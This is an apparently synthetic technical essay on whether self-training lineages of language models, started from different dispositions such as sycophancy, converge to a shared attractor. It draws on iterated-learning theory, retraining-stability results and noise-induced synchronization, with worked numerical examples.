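# Convergence of separately started self-training lineages as evidence for a shared attractor

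## The experiment and the question it answers

Self-training means training a language model on text produced by the model itself or by its predecessor in the same lineage. Repeating this creates a loop in which each newly trained model writes the data for the next round. Much of the research on such loops concerns quality, since rare forms of expression tend to vanish first and the text as a whole then gets worse. A separate question is what behaviour the loop leads to. A model that starts out flattering its users and a model that starts out contradicting them may behave alike after enough rounds. That would be evidence of an attractor, a behaviour that a process moves towards from a range of starting points.

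To test for a shared attractor, an experimenter starts several lineages (chains of models, each made from the output of the one before) from different dispositions, measures the same behaviour in every generation, and checks whether the differences between lineages shrink. The result matters to developers who give a model good values, because if repeated self-training pulls every lineage toward the same dispositions, those values will survive only if they are already close to them.

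### The loop

One generation is a full round of prompting, writing, filtering and training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten such rounds with two models of about 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model received prompts of 50 tokens (word pieces) and wrote 50,000 continuations. Depending on the version of the experiment, a filter then kept all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. Fine-tuning on the remaining passages produced the next generation's model.

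The loop has two forms, which differ in the weights that fine-tuning starts from. In a restarted loop, every generation trains from the same base model, so only data passes from one generation to the next. Guo and colleagues chose this form because it separates damage to the data from drift in the weights, and because it resembles experiments with chains of people, in which every learner starts with the same expectations. Liu and Han (2026) also used a restarted loop in *Break Step*, on a smaller scale. Their models continued 4,200 prompts per generation, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those. In a continued loop, each generation trains from the previous generation's weights, so changes can accumulate in the model as well as in the text.

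Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tried both forms in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. To give a lineage a starting disposition, they fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples of one trait, then ran the loop. The seven traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism that they called "lucky". Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. They mainly wanted to know whether an implanted trait grows within its own lineage. A test of convergence must also score every lineage on the same trait, including the lineages that never received it.

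### One trait, scored from 0 to 100

Sycophancy, for example, can be scored from 0 (a model that never flatters) to 100 (a model that always does). If lineage A starts at 80 and lineage B at 40, the gap between them (the difference in their scores at the same generation) starts at 40 points.

If the loop has an attractor at 20, lineages A and B both fall towards it, and a third lineage that started at 5 would rise towards it. The basin of the attractor is the set of starting scores that lead there. It need not cover the whole scale. If lineages that start above 60 went to 90 instead, the loop would have two attractors, each with its own basin, and A and B would move apart. Drift is change with no pull towards any particular score. A drifting lineage may rise in one generation and fall in the next because of which texts its model happened to write. In correlated drift, several lineages move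 the same way because they share an input, such as a set of prompts that happens to draw blunt answers from every model.

A minimal model puts all of this in one line:

next score = a × score + (1 − a) × m + shared shock + private shock

The point of attraction is m, and the carry-over, a, is the fraction of a gap that remains after one generation. In each generation, the shared shock is the same for every lineage, while the private shock varies between lineages and averages zero. When a equals 1, the term with m disappears and only drift remains, and when a equals 0, each generation does not depend on the one before it.

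Now subtract B's score from A's. Both lineages have the same m and the same shared shock, so both terms cancel:

next gap = a × gap + (private shock of A − private shock of B)

The private shocks average out, so after t generations the average gap is a^t times the starting gap. With a = 0.9, about 35% of the gap remains after ten generations, so 40 points become about 14. With a = 1, the gap stays near 40 on average, though any single pair of lineages will wander above or below that. With a = 0.98, there is still a real pull, but the gap takes about 34 generations to halve and is still about 33 points after ten, so researchers running a short experiment could easily mistake the pull for drift.

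The cancelling matters because lineages can move together without getting any closer. If a = 1 and a shared shock lowers every score by 3 points per generation, then after ten generations A stands at 50 and B at 10. Their curves are parallel and their movements are perfectly correlated, but the gap is still 40. With a = 0.9, m = 20 and no shocks, A would stand at 41 and B at 27. On a plot, both cases look like two lineages declining together, and the only difference that separates them is the gap, which shrinks to 14 in the second case.

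Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, use what is in effect the same model without the shocks. They passed texts down chains of language models with fixed weights, 50 steps per chain, and fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. If the line has slope s, then k chains laid end to end give

s^k × (initial score − l) + l

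where l is the position of the attractor and 1 − s its strength. Their slope covers 50 generations at once, so it corresponds to a^50. An attractor that they would rate at a middling strength of 0.5 therefore has a carry-over of about 0.986 per generation, which is a weak pull over any short run.

The minimal model is too simple. It has a single attractor and a constant a, and its shared shock cancels only because it adds the same number to every score. Shared noise that moves high scores more than low ones can close the gap between scores even when there is no m.

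### Why the starting dispositions must lie far apart

Many experiments repeat a run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. These repeats all start with the same disposition, so they don't count as separately started lineages, and their agreement is not evidence of an attractor. Their starting gap is zero, and multiplying it by a^t gives zero for every value of a, whether or not there is an attractor.

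The spread among the repeats gives only a little information about a. Suppose the private shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points. After ten generations, the scores of lineages that started from one score will have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points if a = 1 and about 6.5 if a = 0.9. Telling these apart takes many lineages. It takes fewer when the lineages start 40 points apart, because the average gap after ten generations is then 40 points if a = 1 and about 14 if a = 0.9.

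Statisticians met the same problem in computer simulation. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, simulated a 100-by-100 grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, by repeatedly resampling each magnet's direction based on its neighbours' directions. They recorded how strongly neighbouring magnets agreed. One run began with the magnets set at random and the other with all of them aligned. After 2,000 steps each run looked settled, but at a different value, and neither run alone showed any sign that it had not converged. In a companion paper, *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (1992), they recommend starting several independent runs from points spread wider than the distribution being sampled, then comparing the variation between runs with the variation within each run.

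The statisticians' example also shows that a gap that stays open does not rule out an attractor, because the pull may just be slow. Both runs were mathematically guaranteed to have the same destination, yet 2,000 steps were not enough to bring them together. Self-training loops have no such general guarantee, so an experimenter does not know whether a common end point exists, or whether the lineages have had time to reach it if it does.

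Random seeds are still useful for measuring the private shocks, which can be large. Roe and colleagues took cases in which a trait had grown over the generations, kept the same starting model, and reran the later generations with ten new seeds. The growth came back in five of the ten runs for sycophancy and in none for "lucky". Running several seeds from each starting point gives both kinds of information. Perez and colleagues ran 20 starting texts with five repeats each, and Guo and colleagues ran two kinds of starting data with five seeds each.

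### What else could make lineages agree

If lineages start far apart and still converge, at least six explanations are possible: an attractor of the learner, a pull from the data, a pull from the evaluator, shared noise, a shared base model, or a floor, ceiling or collapse of the measure.

The word "attractor" does not distinguish among these explanations. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, who brought the idea into the study of culture, insisted that an attractor is a statistical pattern and explains nothing by itself (Buskell 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). Sperber's school explains the pattern by what it calls factors of attraction. These include everything that gives change a direction, although readers often take them to be purely mental (Acerbi and Mesoudi 2015, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*).

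Buskell discusses a toy model of smoking in which people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day, and each member of a new generation picks someone from the old one to learn from. Learning shifts their habits towards 5 or 25 a day, but they prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. The population gathers around 5 and 25 without this preference and at 10 when the preference is strong, even though the learning process is the same. An attractor is therefore a property of the whole pipeline, which in self-training consists of the base model, training method, prompts, data and evaluator. Researchers who disagree about convergence between lineages disagree about which part of the pipeline causes it.

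The most interesting possible explanation is that the learner's architecture and training method favour some behaviours over others, and that repetition brings out this bias. Proofs of this kind exist for idealised learners that reason by the rules of probability. If so, the end point should stay the same when the experimenter replaces the data, the evaluator and the base model.

A common base model can also make lineages converge, even if the training method has no such preference. Suppose the base model scores 20 on sycophancy, and each generation of a restarted loop moves 90% of the way from the base model's score to the score of the model whose text it learns from. The next score is then 20 + 0.9 × (score − 20), which is the minimal model with a = 0.9 and m = 20. The lineages converge because imitation is imperfect, so each generation falls back slightly towards 20. Roe and colleagues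 give lossy imitation as the reason traits in their restarted loops mostly faded or held steady.

Shared data also lead to the same equation. If a tenth of every training set is the same human-written text, with an average score of 30, and the models reproduce the average of their training data, then a = 0.9 and m = 30. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly describes self-training as a weighted average of outside correction and what the model already had. With no outside text and no sampling or fitting errors, the best fit to the data is the model that generated the data, so a would be 1 and there would be no pull toward m. Lineages can also share text with each other, in which case they are not separately started in any useful sense. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites experiments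 in which models came to write alike because they drew on one memory or trained on each other's output.

An evaluator that selects the training data can also pull lineages in a particular direction, as the choice of whom to learn from does in the smoking model. If one judge prefers blunt answers and filters the text of every lineage, all of them get blunter. An evaluator that only measures the result can still mislead by giving the same score to texts that a careful reader would find quite different.

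So the base model, the data and the evaluator can each produce the same closing curve as the learner. The curve alone can't show which of them produced it, but an experimenter can test each part by changing it, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether m changes.

Common noise can make lineages converge without a preference anywhere in the pipeline. Liu and Han studied vLLM, a program that generates text from language models in large batches. When a batch runs under one fixed seed, every request receives the same random draws, and a loop that reuses the seed gets the same draws again in the next generation. The draws depend on the seed, the position in the text and the token's number in the vocabulary, but not on the model. Different models with the same token numbering therefore tend to write the same words in the same places, even before any training. Training then makes the models more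 likely to write these words. Two lineages with opposite dispositions could end on the same stock phrase this way. Shared shocks cancel in the minimal model, but that does not prevent this kind of convergence, because this noise does not add the same amount to every score.

The remaining explanation is that both lineages reached the end of the scale. In the drift example above, where every score falls by 3 points per generation, B reaches 0 after 14 generations and can go no lower, and A reaches 0 after 27. By then the gap has closed completely, even though a = 1 and there is no attractor. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, toxicity soon settled in a narrow peak around 0, the lowest possible score, so agreement between chains on toxicity is weaker evidence of a shared attractor than agreement in the middle of a scale would be.

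Collapse can also produce false agreement at the top of the scale. One of the "lucky" lineages that Roe and colleagues trained reached roughly the maximum score when its replies had become little more than strings of lucky emojis. Guo and colleagues warn that a standard measure of how systematically form follows meaning in a language can similarly rise when both form and meaning have collapsed. Plain resampling may be enough to cause collapse. In the simple word-sequence models of *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), refitting a model to its own output shrinks the vocabulary with each generation, rare words first. The share of text replaced each time affects how fast words are lost but not where the loss ends. Two lineages that lose words in this way can have the same low diversity score but keep different words.

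## Theory: when repeated learning forgets its starting point

The minimal model takes the carry-over a and the point of attraction m as given, but for one idealised kind of learner, both follow from how it learns. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns a language from the previous learner's output. They proved that the first language eventually stops affecting the chain, which ends up reflecting the learners' own biases.

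### A chain of learners returns to its prior

The proof concerns learners that follow Bayes' rule. Each learner has a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before the learner sees any data. In the study of language a hypothesis is a language, and in self-training it could be a disposition. When data arrive, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that this hypothesis would have produced the data, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The learner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

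Griffiths and Kalish treat a prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. A prior in this sense need not be a belief, so it can also reflect limits on memory and the preferences of a general-purpose learning algorithm.

Each learner sees only its predecessor's data, so its hypothesis depends on its predecessor's hypothesis and on no earlier one. The sequence of hypotheses is therefore a Markov chain.

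If the hypotheses held by a large number of lineages occur in the same proportions as in the prior, the lineages produce each kind of data as often as the next learners expect. When those learners use Bayes' rule to draw new hypotheses from the data, the draws again occur in the proportions of the prior. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, meaning that another generation leaves it unchanged.

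Second, a Markov chain with finitely many states has only one stationary distribution if every state can eventually lead to every other. If the chain also doesn't revisit states at a fixed period, it approaches that distribution from any start. Over successive learners, the probability of holding a given hypothesis therefore approaches its prior probability, whatever hypothesis the first learner held.

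Alternating between drawing hypotheses from data and drawing data from hypotheses is a standard statistical method called the Gibbs sampler. Gelman and Rubin used it on their grid of magnets, where it settled slowly.

Griffiths and Kalish checked the result in a simulation with 260 small languages. In four of them, each part of an utterance stood for one part of the meaning, and in the other 256 each meaning had an arbitrary word. The four systematic languages together had a prior probability of either 50% or 1%, and each learner saw between one and ten utterances. When learners drew their language from the posterior, each language's long-run frequency matched its prior probability, however many utterances the learners saw. More utterances only made lineages keep a language longer before switching.

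### A worked example with two hypotheses

Suppose that a model can be either flattering or blunt. The learners' prior gives 0.7 to flattering and 0.3 to blunt, and each learner sees a single answer, which matches its predecessor's disposition 90% of the time. After a flattering answer, the posterior probability of flattering is

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.955

and after a blunt answer it is

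0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.206.

A flattering model gives a flattering answer 90% of the time, so its successor is flattering with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 ≈ 0.88. The successor of a blunt model is flattering with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.28. If a share p of the lineages is flattering now, the share in the next generation is 0.88p + 0.28(1 − p). The share stays the same from one generation to the next when p = 0.7, which is the prior.

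The difference between the two transition probabilities, about 0.6, is the carry-over. Each generation keeps about 60% of whatever influence the start still had:

| Generation | Flattering, if the start was flattering | Flattering, if the start was blunt | Difference in points | Pairs with opposite starts that now agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 28.1% | 59.9 | 33% |
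| 2 | 80.8% | 44.9% | 35.9 | 47% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 64.6% | 7.7 | 57% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 0.6 | 58% |

After ten generations the starting disposition has almost no effect, yet 42% of the pairs still disagree, and waiting longer does not reduce the disagreement. Once two independent lineages have settled into their long-run probabilities, both are flattering with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are blunt with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree only 58% of the time. Each lineage also keeps switching. A flattering lineage turns blunt after about eight generations on average, and a blunt one turns flattering after three or four.

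So the lineages converge in distribution. They come to have the same probability of each disposition, but any two of them may still differ in a given generation. An experimenter who runs one lineage from each start could find one flattering and one blunt after ten generations and wrongly conclude that there is no shared attractor. Running many lineages from each start lets the experimenter compare the share of flattering models in each group. Once the lineages have converged, pairs with opposite starts should agree as often as pairs with the same start.

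Dispositions that come in degrees behave in a similar way. Let a lineage's score be the percentage of its answers that are flattering, and let each learner see n answers. Suppose that the prior has an average score of m and carries as much weight as k further answers (formally, a beta distribution). The expected score of the next model is then

(n × score + k × m) / (n + k)

which is the minimal model with a = n/(n + k). With 90 answers per generation and a prior worth ten, a is 0.9. If m is 70, the settled lineages scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A weaker prior scatters them more widely. A prior that favours no score over any other would spread settled lineages evenly from 0 to 100, although all of them would have the same attractor in the sense of a stable distribution.

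### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The result depends on learners drawing from the posterior at random. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example with one answer, such a learner adopts the disposition that the answer matches, because a prior of 0.7 cannot outweigh an answer that is right 90% of the time. The carry-over rises to 0.8 and half of the settled lineages are flattering, so the prior has no effect. If the prior for flattering were 0.95, the learner would choose flattering whatever it saw, and every lineage would be flattering after one generation.

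The end point also depends on how much the hypotheses have in common. Suppose that half of the answers concern matters on which flattering and blunt models behave alike. These answers carry no information about which disposition is correct, so a learner that maximises chooses the one that the prior favours. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, about 92% of settled lineages are then flattering for any prior on flattery between 0.5 and 0.9. Even a prior of 51 to 49 produces a majority of 92 to 8, whereas learners that draw at random would keep the split at 51 to 49.

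Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Fine-tuning returns one set of weights rather than drawing them from a posterior. But its resemblance to a maximising learner is also loose, since a single set of weights can produce a 70–30 mixture of flattering and blunt answers and pass this mixture on. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether fine-tuning exaggerates a small preference. If it does, the shared end point may be much more extreme than the base model's behaviour.

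### Learners whose priors differ

The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior. If the learners in one lineage have a prior of 0.7 for flattering and those in another have 0.3, each lineage converges to its own prior and the difference between them stays at 40 points. If learners with the two priors alternate within one lineage, the share of flattering models swings between about 0.55 and 0.45 and does not settle at either prior.

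A restarted loop, with its single base model, comes close to meeting the assumption. In a continued loop, each model also inherits the preferences that earlier rounds produced. In an idealised version of the continued loop, each learner takes its predecessor's posterior as its prior and sees data generated from a hypothesis sampled from that posterior. On average, data generated from a learner's own beliefs leaves those beliefs unchanged, so the expected probability of flattering stays constant, even though each lineage gradually becomes certain of one disposition. If one lineage starts with a probability of 0.9 for flattering and another with 0.2, then over many runs the first ends up flattering in 90% of them and the second in 20%. The average gap stays at 70 points, and a is 1.

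In a related experiment with people, each participant in a chain redraws a picture from memory, and the picture drifts towards what people expect to see. Chazelle and Wang (2016) note in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that the experiment fails when one person plays every role in turn, since only a change of learners keeps the chain from building up a long-term memory. Real continued loops lie between the two idealised cases, because the architecture and training method stay the same even as the weights change. But a researcher who finds that restarted lineages return to the base model's behaviour cannot assume that continued lineages will too.

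### Several basins and slow chains

The second step of the proof requires a path from every hypothesis to every other. Without one, a lineage may enter a state it can never leave, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. If flattering and blunt models never give the same answer and never make mistakes, both dispositions are sinks. Each learner copies its predecessor perfectly, so the starting disposition determines the end point even though all learners have the same prior. The two dispositions are then separate attractors, each with its own basin.

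Rare mistakes remove the second attractor in theory, but perhaps not within the length of an experiment. If an answer matches the model's disposition 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, the lineages still have a single stationary distribution with 70% flattering, but about 95% of the starting difference would remain after ten generations. That would look just like two basins. Griffiths and Kalish saw a similar slowdown in their 260-language simulation. When learners chose the most probable language and the systematic languages had half of the prior probability, a lineage could move between systematic languages only through mistakes in production, so the chains stayed in one language for a long time.

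More data per generation slows forgetting for the same reason. In the two-hypothesis example, the carry-over rises from 0.6 with one answer to 0.89 with three and 0.998 with ten. With ten answers, the influence of the start takes about 320 generations to halve, though the settled share is still 70%. On the continuous scale, a gap takes about 0.7 × n/k generations to halve. With n = 50,000 passages in each generation, as in the loops that Guo and colleagues ran, and a prior worth only k = 10 passages, halving takes about 3,500 generations.

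Forgetting can be faster than this in fine-tuning, because a short round of training at a low learning rate keeps the weights close to the base model, much as a prior worth thousands of passages would. The number of passages alone therefore does not determine a, and an experimenter has to estimate a from the lineages. Guo and colleagues expect their large sample to make biases amplify more slowly than in human experiments, but not to stop the amplification.

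Chazelle and Wang worked out how fast the amount of data must grow for a chain never to forget. If every learner sees the same number of items, each generation has the same small chance of misidentifying the language. Over unlimited generations, these chances add up until the first language is lost. If the number of items grows with the logarithm of the generation number, the chances shrink so quickly that their sum stays below any limit chosen in advance. For a finite set of n hypotheses, it is enough that learner t sees

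(4/d²) × ln(n × t / (e × p))

items, where p is the prior probability of the starting hypothesis, e is the acceptable risk of losing it, and d measures how different its data are from those of the most similar alternative.

For the blunt disposition in the example, d² is 0.64. To keep the risk of loss below 5%, the first learner needs 31 answers, the hundredth needs 60 and the ten-thousandth needs 89. This slow growth is enough to reverse the outcome, so a prior of 0.7 for flattering never takes over. In a version with continuous hypotheses and bell-shaped distributions, Chazelle and Wang's guarantee requires the number of items to grow roughly in proportion to the generation number.

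The proof assumes learners that draw from the posterior, so its numbers do not carry over to fine-tuning. It still implies that the size of the training set is part of the process in an experiment, because two sets of lineages that differ only in how much text each generation passes on may differ in whether they forget their starting point at all.

### What this predicts for language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. They warn that if a researcher ignores this difference, the loop may degenerate instead of revealing a prior. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and uses its answer to each prompt to build the next one. They assume that a model learning from examples in its prompt approximates Bayes' rule.

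Some evidence suggests that learners the theorem doesn't cover still move towards their biases. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) with 300 generations of ten simple neural networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, words such as "all" or "some", and had a slight bias towards monotone ones. "More than three" is monotone because adding cases can never make it false, while "an even number of" is not. The chains came to produce monotone quantifiers from random starting points. These networks were far smaller than a language model, and their bias concerned what was easy to learn, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any forecast about sycophancy.

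Ren and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to large language models. According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), they showed that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in the models' priors. Guo and colleagues note that the models learned from examples in their prompts. The models' weights did not change, so the finding does not establish what happens under fine-tuning.

"Amplify" can also mean two things here. When learners sample from the posterior, a chain reveals a bias that is hard to see in one learner, because the prior acts in every generation while the starting data act only once. The bias never grows beyond the prior. When learners maximise, the bias can grow well beyond the prior, as in the step from 51% to 92%. A rising curve is consistent with both, and only an independent estimate of the prior can distinguish them.

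For fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues replace the abstract prior with four biases that they expect a language model to have. Training on the next token favours frequent forms, and networks tend towards simple patterns. Writing one token at a time favours text that is coherent over short stretches. Finally, the loop compresses language without any need to use it for communication. These biases lead to predictions about vocabulary and structure, but not about whether a model should become more flattering or more pessimistic. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some shared pull, but does not predict which way it would move a given disposition.

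### Generative models that keep some real data

Another line of theory starts from the equations for training generative models and does not assume Bayesian learners. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) analysed a continued loop in which every generation trains on the original real data plus λ synthetic items for each real one. The best possible fit to the real data is a fixed point of this loop for every λ. A model with this fit produces synthetic data that agree with it, so retraining leaves its weights unchanged.

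A fixed point attracts nearby models only if small errors shrink. Bertrand and colleagues prove that they do when

λ × (1 + Lε/c) < 1/2

where ε is the distance between the best available model and the real data, c is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones, and L is how much this sharpness can change from one piece of data to another. If the model family can match the data perfectly, ε is 0 and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so real data must make up more than two-thirds of the training set.

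The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a model learns the average of a bell-shaped distribution, the new average is (real average + λ × old average)/(1 + λ), so a = λ/(1 + λ). This makes a one-third at λ = 1/2 and still only one-half at λ = 1, when there is as much synthetic data as real. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments with pictures of faces, retraining on an even mixture gave images about as good as retraining on real data alone, while training only on generated images made them worse.

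The proof assumes an unlimited supply of samples, though a second theorem shows that with finite samples the models are very likely to stay near the best one. It also assumes that the fit worsens in every direction away from the best weights. Large language models do not literally satisfy this assumption, because in parts of the network one can double one matrix of weights and halve the next without changing any output. The model's behaviour might still be stable even though the individual weights cannot all be, but that would need its own proof.

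The third assumption, that models start close enough to the best fit, is the most important for lineages with different starting dispositions. A researcher who plants sycophancy in one lineage and bluntness in another moves both away from the best fit, perhaps too far for the theorem to apply. A model family may also have several such fixed points, each with its own neighbourhood. Where the theorem does apply, the lineages converge because of the real data they share.

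### When outside data run out

Many experiments on dispositions use no real data after the first generation. Bertrand and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where each generation fits a bell-shaped distribution to samples from the last, the spread shrinks to zero from any starting point. It shrinks more slowly when each generation draws more samples. In one dimension, the expected spread takes about 275 generations to halve with 100 samples per generation, and about 140,000 generations with 50,000 samples.

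The average, however, has a carry-over of 1, because sampling error shifts it a little in each generation and nothing corrects the shift. Two lineages that start with different averages will each narrow to a point, but on average those points will be as far apart as the starting averages were.

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) bases a general argument against unlimited self-improvement on two effects. The first is a loss of entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. If each generation overfits a finite sample of the previous generation's output, it loses whatever the sample missed. The second is random drift, in which the distribution's average begins to wander as the share of real data falls towards zero.

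Fine-tuning only partly fits the first argument. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so text missing from one sample can return later, unless sampling cuts off unlikely tokens. One or two training passes over a large dataset also don't necessarily cause overfitting. Zenil has since retitled the paper *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. In this version, Zenil says the claim that entropy must fall in every generation is too strong, and accepts that the share of real data may vanish without causing collapse.

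For pure resampling with a fixed sample size, the later version retains a firmer result, that the process ends in a single surviving state, selected at random. The starting disposition determines the odds. Suppose that 80% of the answers in lineage A are flattering and 40% in lineage B, and that each generation draws a new set of answers at random from the old one. The expected percentage never changes, so A ends up entirely flattering with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. Every lineage collapses to one kind of answer, but across many runs the average share of flattering answers remains 40 percentage points higher in A than in B.

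Zenil's equation for the average is the minimal model with a carry-over that changes each generation. The carry-over equals one minus that generation's share of real data. When that share falls toward zero, whether lineages forget their start depends on how fast it falls. If the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, 9% of the starting gap is left after ten generations, and the gap keeps shrinking toward zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

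Individual lineages can also move further apart as they forget their starting point. With the slower decline and private shocks of 3 points per generation, the scores of lineages with the same start have a standard deviation of about 17 points after 100 generations, and this spread keeps growing while the average gap between the groups closes.

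## Theory: how shared inputs make lineages agree

Private shocks spread lineages out, which can hide a shared attractor, but shared inputs can make lineages agree even if the learner has no attractor. Some shared inputs close the gap between lineages, while others only move the lineages in parallel.

### Noise that pushes every score equally

In the minimal model, a shared shock adds the same number to every score and drops out of the gap. *Synchronization by noise* (Flandoli, Gess and Scheutzow, 2014) gives a continuous-time version, in which a quantity decays towards zero at a constant rate while noise perturbs it. If two copies receive the same noise, the pull towards zero alone shrinks the gap between them by a factor of e^(−t), however strong the noise is.

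Shared noise does change how the convergence looks. Each generation multiplies the existing variance between lineages by a² and adds the variance of the private shocks. For a below 1, the two effects balance when the variance between lineages is

private variance / (1 − a²)

The shared variance moves the group as a whole, so it does not appear in this formula. The group's centre fluctuates around m with a variance of about shared variance / (1 − a²).

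Suppose that a = 0.9 and that the standard deviation is 1 point for the private shocks and 5 points for the shared shocks. The lineages then settle around a common centre with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, while that centre varies around m with a standard deviation of 11.5. An experimenter with 20 lineages would calculate a standard error of half a point for their average, but repeating the whole experiment with new shared shocks would typically move that average by about 11 points. The tight cluster therefore overstates how firmly the process fixes the behaviour, and adding lineages does not correct this, because they all receive the same shared shocks.

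Correlation is no better a guide, because it depends only on the ratio of shared to private variance. In this example, the scores of two settled lineages have a correlation of 0.96 over time, and the correlation would be the same for any a below 1.

### Noise in a system with two stable states

Shared noise can close a gap when the pull differs from place to place. Suppose that a loop has two stable scores, 35 and 65. In each generation, a lineage below 50 moves halfway to 35, a lineage above 50 moves halfway to 65, and then each receives a shock. Without noise, lineage A at 35 and lineage B at 65 would stay 30 points apart forever. With shared shocks, they might develop like this:

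| Generation | Shared shock | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| 1 | +6 | 41 | 71 | 30 |
| 2 | −9 | 29 | 59 | 30 |
| 3 | +24 | 56 | 86 | 30 |
| 4 | −5 | 55.5 | 70.5 | 15 |
| 5 | +3 | 63.3 | 70.8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | −20 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 3.8 |
| 7 | +2 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.9 |

The lineages move in parallel until the shock of +24 carries A across the border at 50. Both then move toward 65, and the gap halves each generation. When the shock of −20 arrives, they are so close that both cross back. Only a shock that leaves them on opposite sides of the border could separate them again, and this becomes less likely as the gap shrinks. The lineages now agree, but they may move together from one state to the other at any time.

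Independent shocks don't bring lineages into lasting agreement the way shared shocks do. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of a shock large enough to put any lineage in the upper state, and a 10% chance of one large enough to put any lineage in the lower state. If two lineages start in opposite states and share their shocks, the probability that they still disagree after ten generations is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If each has its own shocks, the probability is about half from the tenth generation on.

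A single lineage behaves the same way whether the shocks are shared or independent, spending half its time in each state. The carry-over is also the same in both cases, with the gap between lineages with high and low starts shrinking by a factor of 0.8 per generation when averaged over many repeats of the experiment. The difference appears only within one experiment, where shared shocks gather all the lineages in one state and independent shocks leave some in each.

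Crauel and Flandoli (1998), in *Additive Noise Destroys a Pitchfork Bifurcation*, proved a general result of this kind for the equation

change in x = (αx − x³) dt + noise

If α is positive and there is no noise, x settles at √α or −√α, depending on which side of zero it started. When every copy receives the same noise, however weak, all copies converge to each other with probability one. The two basins disappear, and every copy approaches a single moving point, wherever it started.

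The proof gives no limit on how long agreement takes, however. If the large shocks in the example above had a 0.1% chance in each direction instead of 10%, about 98% of the pairs would still disagree after ten generations. Callaway, Doan and colleagues (2013), in *The dichotomy spectrum for random dynamical systems and pitchfork bifurcations*, add that when there are two stable states, small gaps between copies have some probability of growing on average over any finite observation period. An experimenter could therefore see lineages separate in a process that will eventually bring them together.

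Flandoli and colleagues extended the convergence result to several dimensions, with noise acting in all of them. Without noise, the stable states form a ring or a sphere. *Noise dependent synchronization of a degenerate SDE* (2016) examines noise that acts in only some directions. *Synchronization by degenerate noise* (2025) returns to this example and reports that copies still converge if the noise acts in two or more directions. If it acts in only one, they converge when the noise strength is at least 2 and do not converge when it is below 1/2.

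In the equations, one dimension can run from blunt to flattering and the other from pessimistic to optimistic, with zero as neutral in both. If noise acts only on flattery, a pessimistic lineage can never become optimistic, because the pull towards optimism vanishes at neutral and no noise carries the lineage across. When the noise is weak, pessimistic and optimistic lineages stay on their own sides of neutral. Strong noise often drives flattery to extreme values, where the pull also shrinks values on the other dimension, so the lineages converge on neutral between pessimism and optimism. Shared noise may therefore align lineages in one behaviour but not in another.

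### Noise without a preferred state

Shared noise can also produce agreement when there are no stable states to choose between. An oscillator, such as a regularly firing neuron, returns to its rhythm after a disturbance, but nothing corrects its phase (its position in the cycle), so a is 1 for phase. Teramae and Tanaka showed in *Robustness of the noise-induced phase synchronization* that weak common noise still synchronizes identical, unconnected oscillators from any starting phases.

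This happens because the same push shifts an oscillator by different amounts at different points in its cycle. Let Z be the sensitivity to a push at each phase and D the strength of the noise. Small gaps then shrink at an average rate of

D × average of (slope of Z)²

With D = 0.1 and a sensitivity that follows a sine curve, the gap typically halves in a little over two cycles. The rate at which it shrinks is zero only if the sensitivity is the same at every point in the cycle. In that case the noise moves all oscillators by the same amount, as the shared shock does in the minimal model.

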